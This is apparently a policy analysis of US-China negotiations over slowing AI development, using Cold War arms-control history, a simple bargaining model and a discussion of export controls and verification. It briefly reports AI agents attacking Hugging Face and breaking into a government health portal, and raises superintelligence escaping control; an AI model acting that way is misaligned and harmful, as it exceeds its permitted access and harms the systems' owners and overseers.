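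Some people who urged the United States to win the AI race have become more worried about controlling superintelligence. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and he published an essay warning that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

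### The Baruch Plan and later arms control

Sceptics of an agreement say great powers never give up a decisive technology. Their best example is the failure to control nuclear weapons in 1946. That June, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would also inspect every country, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

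The Soviet Union replied within a week that existing bombs should be destroyed before inspections began. Each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have stopped their own project and admitted inspectors while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet bomb project, which was already under way. That July, during the negotiations, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

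Later negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. In 1963, the two countries set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1972, they froze the number of their missile launchers and strictly limited missile defences. In 1987, they agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles and to let inspectors watch the destruction.

Unlike in 1946, both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1972, so neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage. Their arsenals were roughly equal, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without entering its territory. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also shown both governments how easily they could stumble into nuclear war.

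The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is the best counterexample to the sceptics. A working defence might have been decisive, because it could have let one side attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences anyway, partly because each feared how the other would respond. But the defences of 1972 were expensive and unreliable, so neither side gave up much, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

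Great powers can therefore agree to limit powerful weapons, but in these cases both sides had the weapons first. A slowdown before superintelligence would be more like the Baruch Plan, because it would have to work while one country was ahead. It would also have to work before anyone had the technology, and sooner than nuclear arms control did. The first test ban came 17 years after Baruch's proposal, and the first limits on missiles came after 26.

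AI offers one reason for cooperation that negotiators over the atomic bomb lacked in 1946. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might escape the control of the country that built it, each would have a reason to stop even if it expected to win the race.

### What could change either government's mind

Observers most often mention a serious accident as the event that might bring the two governments to agree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects military AI to keep making deadly mistakes until a "catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". There is some precedent for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April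 1986.

The convention adopted after Chernobyl required countries to report nuclear accidents but did not limit nuclear power. AI incidents have had a similar effect so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. By the end of September, Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel, though the incidents may not have been the reason. A larger incident might lead to stricter measures, but it could speed up the race if either government blamed it on an attack by the other.

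Warnings from people who build AI have had less effect. Amodei's essay in September persuaded some other company leaders, but Trump rejected it. When Wang published his own essay in November, Ansari asked how many more warnings Congress would need before it acted.

Elections could change American policy. The Republicans lost ground in the 2026 midterms, and a future Congress might regulate companies more strictly. But Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, saw no change in Trump's basic approach to China after the vote, and Trump remains president until January 2029. If forecasts that AI research will be automated by 2028 are right, waiting for a new president could take too long.

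The most important change in China would be Xi concluding that superintelligence was near. He might then fear losing control of it and want an agreement, or fear an American monopoly and order a national project. Which fear was stronger could depend on whether Washington had already made him a credible offer.

New chip rules, a crisis over Taiwan or the end of the trade truce could lead Beijing to suspend or end the talks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could turn the promised guardrails into a written commitment.

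## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement

The US government is negotiating with China about AI while trying to keep its lead, and some of its advisers recommend doing both. Whether the two efforts help each other depends on how large the lead is, whether the two governments agree about its size, and what the United States would give up for an agreement.

### The lead as bargaining power

Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028 that productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. IFP also wants to extend the American lead to gain "more time and leverage".

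A leader can offer models, chips or safety methods its rival cannot get elsewhere, and it can credibly say that it will probably win if the talks fail. It can also slow down while diplomats negotiate, or make the first concession, because a rival seven months behind cannot immediately take advantage. If the two countries were level, whichever slowed down or conceded first would fall behind. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, basically nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. He thought that with a two-year lead, America might spend six months making its own systems safe.

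IFP expects that a country with a lead would still need an agreement. The compute needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current models in two years through better methods alone. The leader would therefore lose its bargaining power, so it should use that power to seek an agreement before then.

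A simple bargaining model helps to show what a lead can achieve. Suppose a race ends in catastrophe with probability r, which leaves both countries with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets everything, worth 1. An agreement avoids the catastrophe and divides the same benefits. If the leader would win the race with probability P, both countries prefer an agreement when the leader's share, x, satisfies

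(1 − r)P < x < 1 − (1 − r)(1 − P).

If r is 20%, two evenly matched countries could agree on any split that gives each between 40% and 60%. If one country leads and has a 90% chance of winning, its share must be between 72% and 92%. Both ranges are 20 percentage points wide, so the lead does not make an agreement harder to find, but the leader gets better terms. The leader would no longer accept an even split, such as the division of computing power in the proposal for a joint laboratory.

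### How a lead can get in the way

The model assumes that the two governments agree on who would probably win, but they may not. In October 2026, VOA reported that Chris McGuire had said China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, China thinks its own chance is 40%, and both think the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The United States will then want at least 72% of the benefits and China at least 32%. These add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both. An agreement becomes possible if China lowers its estimate of its own chance to 10%, or if both governments raise their estimate of the risk to 30%.

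A lead of several months may therefore be especially bad for negotiations, because it can make American officials confident of winning without persuading Chinese officials that they will lose. McGuire's remark could support trying to build a much larger lead, but that would create other problems.

A lead can hinder an agreement because a leader that can make its own AI safe has less need of one. In the model, the range of acceptable terms is exactly as wide as the risk of catastrophe. If the leader used its lead to cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the range would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5, and a small disagreement about who was winning would be enough to prevent a deal.

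A leader may also refuse to limit a technology because it is ahead. In the late 1960s, the United States was first to test missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. The 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit these warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and put it on larger missiles that could carry more than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

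A laggard also has reasons to reject or break an agreement. The more certain it is of losing, the more it can gain by cheating. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a moderate lead more than doubles the fear of catastrophe that a laggard needs before it will join a pause. The laggard must also trust the leader to keep paying its share, even if the leader becomes too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

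Attempts to widen a lead can also look hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, even though a company executive had written it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to increase the American lead. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) adds that a senior security official, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system. China still held talks on AI later that month. But the demands in those talks have been very small so far, and resentment could matter more if the United States asked China to accept inspectors.

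### Building strength first

Amodei's three-step plan puts coordination among democracies before global coordination. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he returns to the idea of a coalition of democracies that would grow until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

The coalition's members would have to reject the use of AI for repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of practising. To join, China would have to change how it governs, which a treaty on training runs would not require. The coalition therefore seems better suited to winning over undecided countries than to reaching an agreement with China. Amodei proposes separate talks with Beijing, but he writes in his November essay that the United States should pursue them "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would have to accept limits without getting the chips it lacks.

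Negotiating from strength has worked before. In 1979, NATO announced that it would put new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983. Talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987, eight years after NATO's announcement, both sides agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The American missiles probably helped, but so did a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the military.

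There may not be enough time to build a larger lead before negotiating. Increasing the American lead from 8 months to 24 would take at least 16 months. If that effort began in December 2026 and negotiations then took two and a half years, as they did for the 1972 missile agreement, there would be no agreement until late 2030 at the earliest. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have automated AI research by 2028. Talks could start before the lead reached its full size, but the United States would then have much less of the bargaining strength it was waiting for.

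The United States might also never feel strong enough. Qian points out that tests have consistently put China months behind, yet people keep describing it as catching up or about to win. In her view, fear of losing to China makes Americans look for evidence that it has a hidden advantage, so a bigger measured lead may not reassure them. "Get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. A government could guard against this by deciding in advance how large a lead would be enough.

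The greatest danger in acting in this order is that China responds to American strength by starting a national project to build superintelligence. The United States might not discover the project until most of the time for talks was gone. Bauschard warns that China might also attack before the American lead became overwhelming.

### Pausing first

The early pause that Lifland recommends would reverse this order. After pausing, the United States would try to negotiate either the slow, open development described in *AI 2040* (which he calls Plan A) or a long halt like the one MIRI drafted (which he calls Plan S). It would fall back on Plan B, relying on its lead and trying to slow China down, only if the talks failed.

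During the Cold War, rivals responded differently to two unilateral pauses in nuclear testing. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed about a year and a half later. When Kennedy made his offer, both governments wanted a treaty and had been negotiating one for years. China and the United States have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI development.

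An American pause would have to be short unless China joined it. If China continued at full speed, a three-month pause would reduce a seven-month lead to four. If China slowed to 55% of that speed because it had no new American models to learn from, the lead would fall to about 5.3 months. Even then, a complete halt would use up the lead in less than 13 months, and the 1972 agreement took two and a half years to negotiate. A pause could help to start negotiations, but for the United States to keep its lead, China would have to slow down long before they finished.

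If Lifland is wrong about how China would respond, the United States would begin Plan B with a smaller lead and less time for safety work. China might not believe in the pause, since it has no good way to check what American companies are doing in their data centres. The United States could limit the damage by announcing beforehand when it would resume development. Within a few months it would learn whether China was interested in an agreement, and it would still be ahead. This makes a short pause less risky than waiting years to build a lead, if the president is willing to restart on time and the true lead is not much shorter than seven months.

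President Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes it politically easier to build strength first.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines help preserve the American lead. But easing them may be the most valuable concession the United States could offer China in exchange for a slowdown.

It is not clear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". But Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 suggests that the government cares more about ending China's dependence on American chips than about getting more of them. It might therefore value chipmaking machines more than chips.

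Amodei explained in the ChinaTalk interview why some of these concessions are riskier than others. The United States can cut off access to rented chips instantly, although a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained on them. A company that buys chips can train one model after another, and a country that has chipmaking machines can keep making more chips. If Washington wanted to trade, it could start by offering to loosen the restrictions it placed on rented computing power in November 2026, which it could reimpose if China broke the agreement.

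Allowing China more chips is a reversible concession that might persuade it to sign an agreement, but it would also reduce the American lead and make the agreement harder to enforce. Letting China double its compute would shorten the lead by about three and a quarter months, or nearly half, by ChinaTalk's conversion of compute into time. It could also halve the breakout time if China later cheated.

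Export controls can make it easier or harder for inspectors to count AI chips. IFP expects that stricter limits on chipmaking machines would leave American companies making virtually all AI chips. The US government could then keep a register of who owned them, which would help with verification. A ban on selling finished chips can make counting harder, because smugglers hide the chips they bring into China and Chinese factories make others that the American register would not include. Strict limits on machines, combined with monitored access to chips, may therefore be the most useful controls for an agreement.

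China has leverage too. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. New American controls could therefore provoke retaliation instead of concessions.

In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul supports limits on technology that threatens American security but opposes cutting economic ties completely. He argues that China would have less to lose by invading Taiwan if it no longer depended on trade with the United States. By the same reasoning, a China that relied on American computing power would have more to lose by cheating on an AI agreement. But it would also have more reason to build its own chip industry in case Washington cut it off.

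The tenfold American advantage in compute suggests that the controls still matter. This makes them more useful for bargaining, but it also means the United States would lose more by trading them away. The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026) describes an article in which Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after a visit to China that the controls had already failed. If he were right, the United States would lose little by giving them up, but China would have no reason to offer much in return.

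### Which measures help both strategies

| Measure | Effect on a lead | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Prevents a thief from erasing it | Stops a cheater from starting with a stolen model |
| Verification research | Helps American companies slow down together | Helps countries check each other |
| Chip records | Help to catch smugglers | Help to find secret data centres |
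| Incident channel | Little effect | Gives early warnings and builds working contacts |
| Faster American development | Lengthens it | Leaves less time to negotiate |
| Publishing all AI research | Shortens it | Reduces the advantage of secret projects |
| More chips for China | Shortens it | May win China's consent, but makes cheating faster |

Protecting model weights is one of the easiest measures to justify. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a secure data centre for running advanced models would cost $37–50 million as a small prototype and $277–345 million at full scale. Verification research is also useful whichever strategy succeeds, but China may not trust tools that the US government helped to design. IFP acknowledges this but still thinks starting quickly is more important than involving other governments from the beginning. Chinese engineers would presumably have to examine the tools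 before Beijing agreed to use them.

The incident channel mainly helps with an agreement. It could also help a leader slowing down alone, because a warning about a dangerous system in China might give the leader time to protect its networks. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could be useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

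Better evidence of danger would also help both strategies, since it could persuade a leader to use its lead for safety and a rival to sign an agreement. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei told people who wanted a pause that finding such evidence should be their "number one task". Such evidence changed his own views. At Davos in January 2026, he said that America could not slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Eight months later, faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face led him to call for a slowdown, although the American lead had not grown much.

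Other measures become less useful if the opposite strategy succeeds. New American data centres would add little to national security if an agreement capped training runs, though they could still run existing models. Measures against distillation would also matter less, because there would be fewer new models to copy. If the United States instead built a safe superintelligence first, it would no longer need an agreement to slow China down before that point. It would still need ways to find data centres and check how they were used, because other countries could build an unsafe system later.
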